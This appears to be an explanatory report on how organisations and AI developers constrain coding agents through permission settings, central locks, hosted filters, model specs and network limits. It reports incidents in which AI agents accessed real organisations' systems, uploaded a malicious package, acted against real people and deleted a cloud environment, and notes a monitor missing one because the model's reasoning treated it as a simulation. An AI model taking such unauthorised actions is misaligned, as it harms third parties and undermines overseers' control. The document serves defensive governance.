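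A central security team should do better than the researchers did in 2016, because it can look up who owns a project and is already known to its colleagues. Like the legal researchers, it also has some authority. But fixing a website's privacy setting causes the owner little trouble afterwards, whereas removing an allow rule brings back the permission prompts that led someone to add it. A warning that suggests a narrower replacement rule would probably get more teams to act.

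### How late people noticed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long a permissive setting, or its consequences, can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Neither company knew the connection was open, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations.

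The earliest of these cases dates from April, about three months before anyone checked for them. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and had found all three by the next day.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

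Anthropic could run this search because it had kept the transcripts. A company that deleted them after 30 days would have found nothing from January or April if it had started the search in late July.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July didn't notice either. PyPI, the public registry of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but this didn't lead anyone to the open connection.

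Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident involving the PyPI package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. When people use an agent's logs to work out its intentions, the record of what it did is more dependable than its explanation.

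The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents began taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations on July 25. Staff found out on July 28 because the security team's general monitoring had picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but they had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The discovery might have taken longer if the agent had used only ordinary connections.

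Comparing the settings with the approved baseline would have revealed no problem, because the baseline included the internet access. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody had edited the setting, so the edit records described above wouldn't have shown that the exception needed review.

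The third example comes from ordinary operations, and Amazon disputes part of it. The Standard summarises a Financial Times report from February 2026 about a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services the previous December. According to the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that a misconfigured role, not AI, caused the interruption, and that it affected one cost-tracking service in one of the company's 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

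These explanations are compatible, because the role allowed the deletion that the agent chose. Amazon's wording suggests that nobody had noticed how broad the role was before the deletion. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which gives a second person a chance to notice when a role is too broad.

Whether such an event counts as an AI incident depends on who writes it up. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

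These cases probably make detection look better than it is. Each one became public because somebody eventually noticed, and two of the three organisations had detailed transcripts of everything their agents did.

### What organisations say about themselves

Three surveys from the second half of 2026 asked organisations what they could see of their agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one by Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, for the security company Cequence Security. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers another and quotes an executive from the security company Illumio, which may have sponsored the survey. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes a third by Syskit, which sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365.

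| Survey | Respondents | What most of them believed | A more specific answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Enterprise Management Associates | 202 technology and security leaders | 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed | 32.7% gave agents only the access they needed |
| October survey | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes |
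| Syskit | 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK | 91% were confident they could see which agents were active and what they could reach | 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access |

In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 65% of respondents said agents had acted outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Only 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain such an action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. A script can delete a table in seconds, so even the faster group could often only limit the damage.

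The same survey shows why investigations can be slow. About 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. Seven organisations said they usually first learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner.

In the October survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. A company could truthfully say yes after dropping the approval requirement for one minor task, so its agents may still need approval for other actions. About a quarter of respondents chose defining exactly what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least common choice.

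Only 43% of Syskit's respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools on their Microsoft 365 data. The rest had done a partial review or none. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% said they could give an auditor a complete report within an hour.

All the known sponsors sell products that address the problems their surveys found, which gives them a reason to ask questions that make those problems look common. The respondents are mostly managers, who may not know what developers have approved on their own machines. None of the reported questions was about whether a team had loosened an agent's settings, and the surveys cover many kinds of agent, not just coding agents.

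The larger difficulty is that people can report only what they noticed. Suppose agents acted out of scope at all 100 companies in a survey, but only 65 had good enough logs to find out. The survey result would be 65%, the same as if agents had acted out of scope at only 65 companies and all of them had noticed. A company that improves its logging could also appear to get worse from one year to the next.

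An organisation would learn more about how well it notices loosened settings by running a drill. With a manager's agreement, the security team could give one project a harmless allow rule that company policy forbids, then count the days until somebody asks about it.

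## What can an organisation's administrators lock?

A security team that finds a loosened setting can ask the deploying team to change it back, or it can lock the setting centrally. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot (GitHub's coding assistant) all let central administrators lock some settings. But some central settings only supply a default, which can still be changed, and a lock applies only to the sessions that receive it.

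### Requirements and defaults

In Codex, administrators use `requirements.toml` to set limits that users can't override, and `managed_config.toml` to set defaults, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. If a user's choice conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Users can change a managed default during a session, but Codex restores it the next time it starts.

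For example, administrators could use a managed default to turn off network access. A developer who needs to download something can turn it on, and it stays on until the session ends. The developer hasn't broken any rule, and the central file is unchanged, so comparing files wouldn't reveal that the agent had network access. If the administrators instead use a requirement to permit only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, the developer can't select full access.

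For compatibility with older versions, Codex also treats two settings in the defaults file, the approval policy and the sandbox mode, as requirements that permit only the value given. OpenAI's sample of that file sets both but describes them as defaults. Administrators who want to lock a setting should do so in the requirements file, where the meaning is clear.

Claude Code and Copilot each mix locks and defaults in one file, so administrators have to know which entries are locks. In Claude Code, for instance, the model an administrator sets is only a default, and a separate list restricts which models people can pick.

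OpenAI applies both kinds to its own staff. In the excerpts it published in May 2026, the requirements file confines Codex to the sandbox and limits web searches to OpenAI's cached copies of pages. The same file lists network addresses that Codex may reach and one text-sharing site that it may not, and Codex has to ask about unfamiliar addresses. The ordinary configuration file selects an automatic reviewer for requests to leave the sandbox. In these excerpts, OpenAI therefore enforces the sandbox's limits more firmly than the process for approving exceptions to them.

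The company also ties Codex logins to its own ChatGPT workspace, which keeps the activity in its logs. It lets common read-only commands, such as viewing a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), run outside the sandbox without approval. The post explains the design but doesn't measure whether it prevents accidents.

### The main locks

Copilot's locks are the newest of the three. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced the first in June 2026, and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* now lists many more.

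| Lock | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Disable bypass mode | One setting | Leave "never ask" and full access off the permitted lists | One setting |
| Limit the sandbox | Require it and accept only central network addresses | List the permitted modes | Require it and stop commands from leaving it |
| Restrict MCP servers | Central allow and deny lists | Central list of approved servers | Central allow and deny lists |
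| Ignore local permission rules | One setting | None documented for command rules | None documented, but a central rule makes unmatched actions need approval |

Some commands can still run without manual approval after administrators disable bypass mode. Copilot users can turn on assisted permissions, which allow this, unless administrators disable those too. Claude Code likewise has a separate lock for auto mode.

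Making a sandbox mandatory can take several settings. In Copilot, the first turns the sandbox on and stops users from disabling it in their configuration. But when a command needs to run outside the sandbox, the prompt that appears may still let the user turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session. A second setting prevents that, and a third stops Copilot from working at all if the machine can't enforce the sandbox. An administrator who sets only the first could reasonably but wrongly believe that every command runs inside the sandbox.

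How well an allowlist of MCP servers works depends on how the software identifies each server. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) warns that a server's name is not a security control because users choose it. Administrators should list the web address of a remote server or the exact command that starts a local one. Codex requires the name to match, as well as the command or address.

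Even approving an exact command may not determine which version of the code runs. GitHub's sample list approves a browser-control server with the version `latest`, so it permits whatever version the publisher released most recently. Kapner and colleagues found the same weakness in public setups, but here the organisation would have approved it centrally.

An empty or missing list of approved servers also has different effects in different products. In Codex, an empty list disables all servers, and in Copilot it blocks all except the built-in ones. In Claude Code, administrators can set a lock that makes the program accept only a central list, but if they don't supply that list, Anthropic says every server that isn't on the deny list normally loads.

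### One `git push` under different policies

To see how the locks combine, suppose a team's shared Claude Code project file allows `git push` without asking and also selects bypass mode. Current versions ignore bypass mode when a project file selects it, so each member has selected it in their own user settings. The agent finishes a change and tries to push it.

With no central policy, the push runs. Bypass mode is enough to permit it, and the team's allow rule makes no difference.

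Now the administrators add a central deny rule for `git push`, which blocks the command even in bypass mode. The agent still does everything else without a permission prompt, including running far more dangerous commands.

Next, they remove the deny rule and disable bypass mode, so that sessions run in Manual mode. The agent now has to ask before running most commands, but not before `git push`, because no central rule matches that command and the team's allow rule applies. An administrator who disabled bypass mode so that a person would see each push might think the policy was working, because other prompts had reappeared.

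The remaining lock makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except central ones. With bypass mode still disabled, the team's allow rule no longer applies, so the agent has to ask before it pushes. If the administrators turn on this lock without disabling bypass mode, the push runs, because the lock only affects rules and bypass mode isn't one.

| Central policy | `git push` | A command that needs approval and matches no rule |
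| :- | :- | :- |
| None | Runs | Runs |
| Deny rule for `git push` | Blocked | Runs |
| Bypass mode disabled | Runs | Asks |
| Only central rules count | Runs | Runs |
| Bypass mode disabled and only central rules count | Asks | Asks |
| Both of those, plus the deny rule | Blocked | Asks |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic notes that developers can add to central lists of permissions, so a central policy of ten deny rules blocks only ten known dangers and leaves the teams to decide about the rest.

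Recognising only central rules closes that gap, but it also discards the teams' own deny and ask rules. A payments team that had forbidden its agent to touch a billing script, for example, would lose that protection. Anthropic advises administrators to move any such rules into the central policy first.

The lock also makes administrators responsible for every harmless exception. If 20 teams use different test commands, an administrator has to add 20 allow rules centrally or leave developers to approve each test run. The lock can break another product, too. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on Claude Code and uses allow rules to write to the folders a user connects. With the lock on, Cowork loses those rules. In sessions that require approval for edits, it can't display the approval prompt that would replace them, so the writes fail until an administrator adds central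 rules for the folders.

Codex and Copilot treat `git push` differently. In Codex, administrators can set central rules that require a prompt for a command or forbid it, but not rules that allow it. Codex combines these with local rules and applies the most restrictive result, so a team's allow rule can't remove a prompt that administrators require for `git push`. OpenAI's sample policy includes a rule requiring that prompt.

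In Copilot, a central ask rule requires fresh approval for every push, even if the user has turned on bypass mode or permanently approved an earlier push. Once administrators define any permission rule, Copilot also requires approval by default for supported actions that no rule matches. Claude Code has the opposite default. Copilot's default is safer for actions the administrators forgot, but it means that adding one narrow deny rule could produce many new prompts. In VS Code, these detailed rules apply only to some Copilot sessions, while the lock on bypass mode applies more widely.

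### When the policy doesn't arrive

A program that can't load a policy can either run without it, which is called failing open, or refuse to start, which is called failing closed. The choice matters most for policies that an agent downloads.

Claude Code can fetch its policy from Anthropic's servers when it starts and then check for changes every hour. Anthropic says that if a fetch fails, Claude Code by default keeps running with the last policy it downloaded or, on a machine that has never downloaded one, warns the user and runs without the server's policy. Any policy stored on the device still applies. Even when the fetch succeeds, the first session on a machine may run briefly without the server's policy, because Claude Code may open the session before the policy arrives.

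A saved copy of the policy makes failing open less risky. A developer who loses their connection normally works under the last saved policy, which is probably still current. A build machine created afresh for each job has no saved copy, so if it relies on a downloaded policy, every failed fetch leaves it with no policy.

Administrators can require Claude Code to fetch a fresh policy at every start and exit if the fetch fails. Suppose 500 developers each start ten sessions in an eight-hour day. If one fetch in 1,000 fails, the requirement blocks about five sessions a day. An hour's outage of the service that delivers the policy would block about 625. Nearly all of those sessions could have run on a saved policy.

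The requirement adds less disruption than the figure of 625 blocked sessions suggests, though. For customers who connect to Anthropic directly, the policy and the model come from the same internet address, so an outage of the whole address would stop the agent anyway. The requirement adds disruption only when the policy fetch fails and the model is still available, but such a failure could still keep a developer from using the agent to repair a live system.

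The benefit is also limited to sessions that fetch a policy, because other sessions start without waiting. To cover a new machine's first launch, administrators have to put the requirement in a policy on the device.

According to a June copy of OpenAI's documentation, Codex applies downloaded requirements on a "best-effort basis". It uses a valid saved copy if it has one, tries to fetch the requirements if it doesn't, and continues without them if the fetch fails. But *Commit graph*, a page from a public copy of Codex's change history, lists a February 2026 change that made the command-line version fail closed. Either the documentation was out of date or OpenAI later reversed the change. Administrators can check how Codex behaves by blocking the fetch on a test machine.

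Copilot also has a setting that requires a fresh policy at startup. When it is on and the policy download fails, VS Code blocks Copilot's features until a later download succeeds. The command-line tool and the desktop app restrict the affected operations instead.

When a policy arrives but a lock in it is unreadable, current versions of Claude Code generally treat the lock as switched on. If they can't read a central list of deny rules at all, they don't apply the central allow rules either, so the allow rules never take effect without the deny rules. Copilot's command-line tool similarly disables bypass mode if it doesn't recognise the value an administrator entered.

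Claude Code refuses to start if the policy file on a device isn't valid JSON, but it starts normally if the file is missing. A misplaced comma therefore gets fixed quickly because it stops everybody's work, while a laptop that never received the file may go unnoticed for months. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that Copilot also isn't restricted on machines that don't receive the file.

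### Sessions the policy doesn't cover

A correct policy that arrives on time can still miss some of an organisation's agents. For example, policies that administrators write in Anthropic's console don't apply to Cowork sessions. They also don't apply to an automated job that uses a key from the Claude Console, where programmers buy access to the model, because Anthropic records such a key under a separate organisation. A company that owns both organisations may assume that one policy covers them.

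A policy set in the console doesn't reach people who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Their administrators can put a policy on each device or deliver one from their own server, called a gateway. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud can't read a policy file on someone's laptop. An organisation that also uses those sessions needs to write its policy both on its devices and in the console.

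Deny rules can also stop applying when an organisation writes two policies. If a machine receives one policy from the console and another from device management, Claude Code by default uses the console's and ignores most of the other. Suppose the device policy contains 40 deny rules, and an administrator later uses the console for the first time, only to set a default model. Claude Code then switches to the console's policy, and the 40 deny rules stop applying. It doesn't display a warning, though its status page lists the source it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have had the option to merge the policies instead.

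Copilot's controls also have gaps. The controls on bypassing prompts apply only to the interactive versions, such as the desktop app and VS Code (GitHub, 2026). When Copilot runs in the cloud, its central lists of MCP servers don't cover servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using the firewall to block the addresses those servers need.

Anthropic says its server-delivered settings are "not a security boundary". Claude Code enforces them on the user's machine, and on a device the organisation doesn't manage, the user can get around them without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends device-managed settings where stronger enforcement matters, because the operating system can protect those from the user.

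The server-delivered settings are still useful. Most permissive settings described so far came from people who wanted to stop an interruption, and a lock they can't dismiss with a click stops them from loosening the settings. The lock is much weaker against someone determined to remove it, or against malicious code that already runs with the user's rights.

### Limits outside the agent

All the outcomes in the `git push` example depended on Claude Code reading a command and applying a rule to it. The server that receives the push instead checks whether the account is allowed to change that branch.

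If the account has read-only access, the push fails under every policy in the table. It also fails from Codex, from a Python script the agent has just written, and from a session that never received its policy. The same is true if the server accepts changes to the main branch only after a colleague has reviewed them. These limits hold because they depend on the credential's permissions and the repository's rules, not on the agent's settings.

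The controls that administrators lock still have to match the risk. A read-only credential prevents the agent from changing the code but lets it read any password left in it. Protecting the main branch leaves the other branches unprotected. If the agent uses a developer's account, any restriction on the agent also restricts the developer. To avoid this, somebody has to create and maintain a separate account for the agent.

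Network limits also work better when they are enforced further from the command. Anthropic points out that denying Claude Code's web tool doesn't stop a shell command from downloading the same page. If the operating system enforces a list of permitted addresses, that list covers both. The sandbox in Copilot's command-line tool can enforce such a list against direct connections on Mac and Linux, but on Windows the list only restricts programs that follow the proxy settings. A firewall outside the machine works whether or not programs follow those settings.

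Neither kind of network limit distinguishes between uses of a permitted connection. An agent allowed to reach a code-hosting site to download a library may also be able to upload a file there. To prevent uploads, the organisation also has to limit what the agent's credential permits.

Cloud providers let central administrators set some of these limits for every team at once. In Amazon's cloud, for example, service control policies cap what identities in an organisation's accounts can do. These policies don't grant access, so a request succeeds only if the policies allow it and the identity has also been given permission.

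In the earlier example, an agent might have used the engineer's storage role to change a bucket's policy. If a service control policy reserves such changes for a small platform team, the agent's attempt fails, even though its role allows `s3:*`. The agent could still read and overwrite files in other buckets, because the service control policy doesn't restrict those actions.

Service control policies don't restrict identities in the management account, from which a company administers its other accounts, so that account is a poor place to run an agent. A policy that covers 20 teams also has to permit anything that any one of them legitimately needs, unless the administrators write exceptions or group the accounts by purpose. These policies therefore work best for blocking actions that almost nobody should take, such as turning off the audit log.

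Other cloud floors screen text. Google's Model Armor checks prompts and responses for problems such as prompt injection, and its floor settings specify the minimum filters for part of an organisation's cloud. Amazon Bedrock's guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs, and an organisation can require one across its accounts. These floors cover only the model traffic that passes through them, so a team that calls a model elsewhere isn't protected. They also don't do the job of a permission rule, because a text filter is unlikely to block a command such as `git push`, which is harmless as text.

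Anthropic introduced something similar in August. Its *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a check that runs on Anthropic's servers, so it doesn't depend on the settings of a developer's machine. The check sends each prompt and tool result to a server chosen by the customer, which decides whether Claude may see it. This can stop a file of customer records from reaching the model. But a tool result exists only after the tool has run, so checking it can't stop the agent from deleting the records.

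### Different policies for different teams

A single policy for everyone tends to be too loose for a payments team or too tight for a team building a prototype. If it's too tight, people ask for exceptions, and the administrators may end up relaxing it for the whole company. Administrators can instead let the policy vary between teams and control how it varies.

In August 2026, GitHub began letting administrators mark individual Copilot settings as overridable. A team then gets its own file for those settings, and the central value applies to any that the file leaves out. Teams can't change a setting that the administrators haven't marked. Administrators can open the repository containing these files to the whole company, which lets any employee propose a change through a pull request.

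This partly solves the problem of exceptions with no recorded reason, because the request has an author, a date and a description, and someone has to accept it. But GitHub doesn't describe an expiry date for exceptions, so somebody still has to propose removing them.

An override can also remove more than the team intended. Copilot treats the sandbox settings as one unit, so a team's version replaces the entire central version. If the central policy requires the sandbox and stops commands from leaving it, but a team's file only requires the sandbox, the rule against leaving it no longer applies. A reviewer who sees only the new lines might think the team had asked for more protection.

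GitHub's announcement used bypass mode as its main example of something a trusted team could turn back on, but GitHub's current reference says that no team's file can relax a central ban on it. An organisation that wants bypass mode for one team should test whether that team can turn it back on before promising it. The organisation may have to leave the mode enabled centrally and disable it for each of the other teams.

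Codex also supports separate requirements for different groups of users. If a person belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first group policy that matches, so the order of the policies affects which requirements apply. In an example from OpenAI, the first policy limits the sandbox to read-only and a later one requires approval on request. A user who matches both gets only the sandbox limit.

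Copilot instead combines the team files and uses the least restrictive value for each setting. If a developer belongs to both the payments team and a group that tests new AI features, they can do what the test group's file permits while working on payments code, even if the payments file forbids it. This happens because the settings depend on the developer's teams, even when the risk comes from the project they are working on. The first-match rule in Codex has the same weakness if the test group comes first.

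Administrators can also set different Codex sandbox limits for different machines, such as strict limits for laptops and looser ones for development servers. This fits the policy more closely to the danger. OpenAI warns that Codex uses the machine's name only to select a policy, and that the name doesn't prove which machine it is.

GitHub had already used the least restrictive setting to resolve conflicts in Copilot. Large customers can divide themselves into several organisations and let each one choose its own settings. When someone belongs to organisations that chose differently, GitHub says the least restrictive choice applies for many features, including the command-line tool and the cloud agent. One permissive organisation can therefore override stricter ones for the members they share.

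Correcting a central default doesn't necessarily undo the settings it allowed. In November 2025, GitHub fixed a fault that had sometimes let organisations enable Copilot policies without the required permission from central administrators (GitHub, 2025). It left those policies on where organisations had already enabled them, to avoid disrupting their work. That's understandable, but an administrator who read only the new rule would be wrong about which policies were in force.

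Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude Code policies can vary by group. In late November 2026, the page on managed settings said that Enterprise customers could give each group its own configuration from the console, but the page on server-managed settings still said this wasn't supported. The first page is probably right, because in August it said that the console couldn't yet target a group, and Anthropic has since replaced that sentence. Anthropic's *Release notes* mention new "centralized management" for Enterprise customers on November 5 but don't say whether it includes configuration by group.

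Administrators have other, better-established ways to vary the policy. They can use device management to send different Claude Code policies to different groups of machines, or use a gateway to deliver them by user group. Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* describes how they can also require a plugin for one group, offer it to a second and withhold it from a third. This gives a team extra tools without loosening the permission rules for everyone else.

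## What can the agent's developer enforce on every customer?

An administrator can lock settings for one organisation at most. The agent's developer can set limits for every customer, because it trains the model they all use and can filter requests and close accounts. But most of its limits concern what the model will help with rather than which commands a team has approved.

### Fixed and adjustable behaviour

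OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Customers who build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within what the customer allows.

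OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither customers nor users can override, from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. The hard rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. The model should therefore refuse to help a user make a bomb, but it should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a lower-ranking policy against being abusive.

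The model may change its default tone when the conversation suggests a preference, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI doesn't want these two defaults to drift without anyone noticing, which is the same worry administrators have about settings files.

That explanation dates from March, so it describes an earlier version of the Spec. The division seems to remain in the new version, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

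Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution, has a short list of hard constraints. One is that Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, as Fortune (2026) reports. Businesses that build on Claude can change many of its other behaviours within limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic says that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw, so it leaves most behaviour to the model's judgement.

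Neither company's fixed limits would have protected the payments team's customer records. No hard rule forbids deleting rows from a database, because agents often need to do that as part of their work. OpenAI instead gives the model a list of considerations, such as avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the goal, which it has to weigh against finishing the task quickly. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. It classed this as a misunderstanding of the task, which is hard to prohibit with a rule.

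### Why a trained limit can fail

A limit trained into the model applies to every team that uses the model. A model trained to refuse a request will also often recognise it when someone rephrases it, because the model responds to meaning, whereas a deny rule matches only text.

Training makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and no separate program checks the model's answer against the Model Spec and stops a violation. By contrast, a deny rule gives the same result every time it matches.

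OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it can't cover every situation in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Cornelißen (2026) tells teams in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that they can find out how well the models comply only by using them.

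OpenAI tests its models' compliance with the Spec, and says its public test set has 596 prompts covering 225 points, or between two and three prompts per point. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real requests and a model passed all 596, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Two or three prompts are enough to reveal a frequent failure on a single point, but not a rare one. OpenAI also uses more targeted tests, and reports that its models have improved over time.

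Rare failures matter more to a developer than to any one customer. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one in 10,000 dangerous requests. A customer that receives 20 such requests a year has about a 0.2% chance of a failure that year. If all the developer's customers together receive a million a year, the developer should expect about 100 failures.

The failures also aren't independent, because all the customers share one model, just as the 20 teams in the earlier example shared one template. But the developer can correct the model once for everyone, which nobody could do for the copied templates.

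### Filters on the provider's servers

A hosted filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs. It doesn't depend on the model refusing requests, but customers can adjust more of it than you might expect from the name "safety filter".

Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters for the Gemini API, the service through which programmers use Gemini models. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the safeguards). All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers these models safe enough without them for most purposes.

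Other protections stay on no matter what the customer chooses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for people building apps, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections address. It also says Google blocks responses that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers.

Microsoft hosts models from OpenAI and others in its Foundry service and keeps more of the adjustable filters on. These filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Microsoft grades the severity of content in each category as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default blocks medium and high. Any customer can loosen this so that only high-severity content is blocked, but needs Microsoft's approval to loosen it further. Microsoft accepts applications only from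 customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

| Filter | Default | Who can turn it off |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Google: the five adjustable categories | Off | Any customer |
| Google: child sexual abuse material | On | Nobody |
| Microsoft: hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Blocks medium and high severity | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft: jailbreak attempts | On | Any customer |
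| Microsoft: instructions hidden in documents | Off | Any customer |

The last two rows come from Microsoft's instructions for the older version of its portal, and they matter most for agents. A coding agent rarely has reason to produce hate speech, but it constantly reads files and web pages that may contain hidden instructions, known as prompt injections. Microsoft requires approval to turn off the hate speech filter but leaves the filter for hidden instructions off until the customer turns it on.

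Approval may also depend on how the customer runs the model. For some models in its catalogue, Microsoft lets customers disable content filtering on individual endpoints, the addresses their programs send requests to.

### Small differences in how filters work

Two filters with the same name and threshold may block different content. The Gemini API filters content only by how likely it is to be harmful. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though most people would consider the second more severe. By default, Google Cloud's API for Gemini also filters by severity, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The Google Cloud console uses only probability.

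Google Cloud also has two settings that turn off blocking. `OFF` returns no safety scores and is the default for current models. `BLOCK_NONE` returns scores so that customers can apply their own rules, but Google restricts who can use it. One code sample on the same page still gives medium as the default threshold, so a team that wants a filter should set the threshold explicitly.

In both services, teams can often choose their own filter settings. A program that uses the Gemini API sends its filter thresholds with each request, so two teams in one company can use the same model with different settings. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a request can specify an existing filter configuration to use in place of the one set for the model.

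Microsoft says that a guardrail assigned to an agent built in its own agent service completely replaces the guardrail on the agent's model. Suppose an administrator sets the model to block violent content of medium and high severity, and a team gives its agent a guardrail that blocks only high severity. Medium-severity content then gets through, even though the model's configuration still looks strict. If the team's guardrail has no control for tool calls, Microsoft doesn't check them.

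The threshold labels are also easy to misread. The "Low" threshold is the strictest because it flags everything of low severity and above, but Microsoft's overview of guardrails calls it the least restrictive. Anyone who changes the setting should test it with sample text.

Filter improvements may not reach every customer either. Google says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for model versions it has already released, so a customer that stays on an old version keeps the old filter.

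Like the cloud text filters described earlier, these can't replace permission rules. Microsoft's task adherence control, which is in preview, works on agents as well as models, and its name suggests a closer fit. Customers still decide whether to use it.

### What changes when someone else hosts the model

On its own service, the developer can retrain the model, change the filters, retire an old version or suspend a customer. It loses some of these powers when another company hosts the model.

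Microsoft says the OpenAI models it sells run in its own environment and don't interact with OpenAI's services. Customers' prompts aren't available to OpenAI. If a Microsoft customer misuses one of these models, Microsoft has to notice and act.

Microsoft monitors for signs of repeated abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review, first by software and then by people if necessary. Some customers can't let Microsoft's staff read their data, because it is too confidential or because they have no right to permit it, so Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to have human review turned off. Automated review may continue, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of losing access.

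The model's developer can keep legal rights even after it gives up technical control. Microsoft applies xAI's acceptable use policy to xAI's models. Microsoft's terms for certain Llama models let Meta, the models' developer, enforce those terms directly. Meta could then act against a customer it doesn't supply, but it would first have to learn about the violation.

A coding agent's model and the program around it can also come from different companies. A customer may get Claude from Amazon while running Anthropic's Claude Code program. Anthropic can still change how a new version of the program treats permission rules, as it did for `find`.

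### Models that customers can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the developer. The developer can release a better version, but it can't make anyone install it or withdraw the copies already in use. Filters hosted by the developer no longer apply to these copies, so customers who want filters have to run their own.

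Limits built in before release therefore matter more. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it published on November 4, 2026. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Moonshot's change doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This isn't surprising, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill. Finding a bug to exploit takes mostly the same ability as finding one to fix, and Moonshot could hardly remove that ability and still sell a good coding model.

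One advantage of removing knowledge from a model, rather than training it to refuse, is that a cleverly worded request can't bring the knowledge out. But a customer can train its own copy further, which may restore some of it. Removal also affects people who test their own systems for weaknesses, because a model without the skill can't help them while refusing attackers.

### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

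Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write in a company's style. It is the main way a customer can alter the model itself, which settings files can't change. Customers can fine-tune downloaded models freely, and several providers offer fine-tuning for the models they host.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the training examples are harmless. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, a widely used dataset, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5%. Meta's Llama 2 went from 0.3% to 16.1%.

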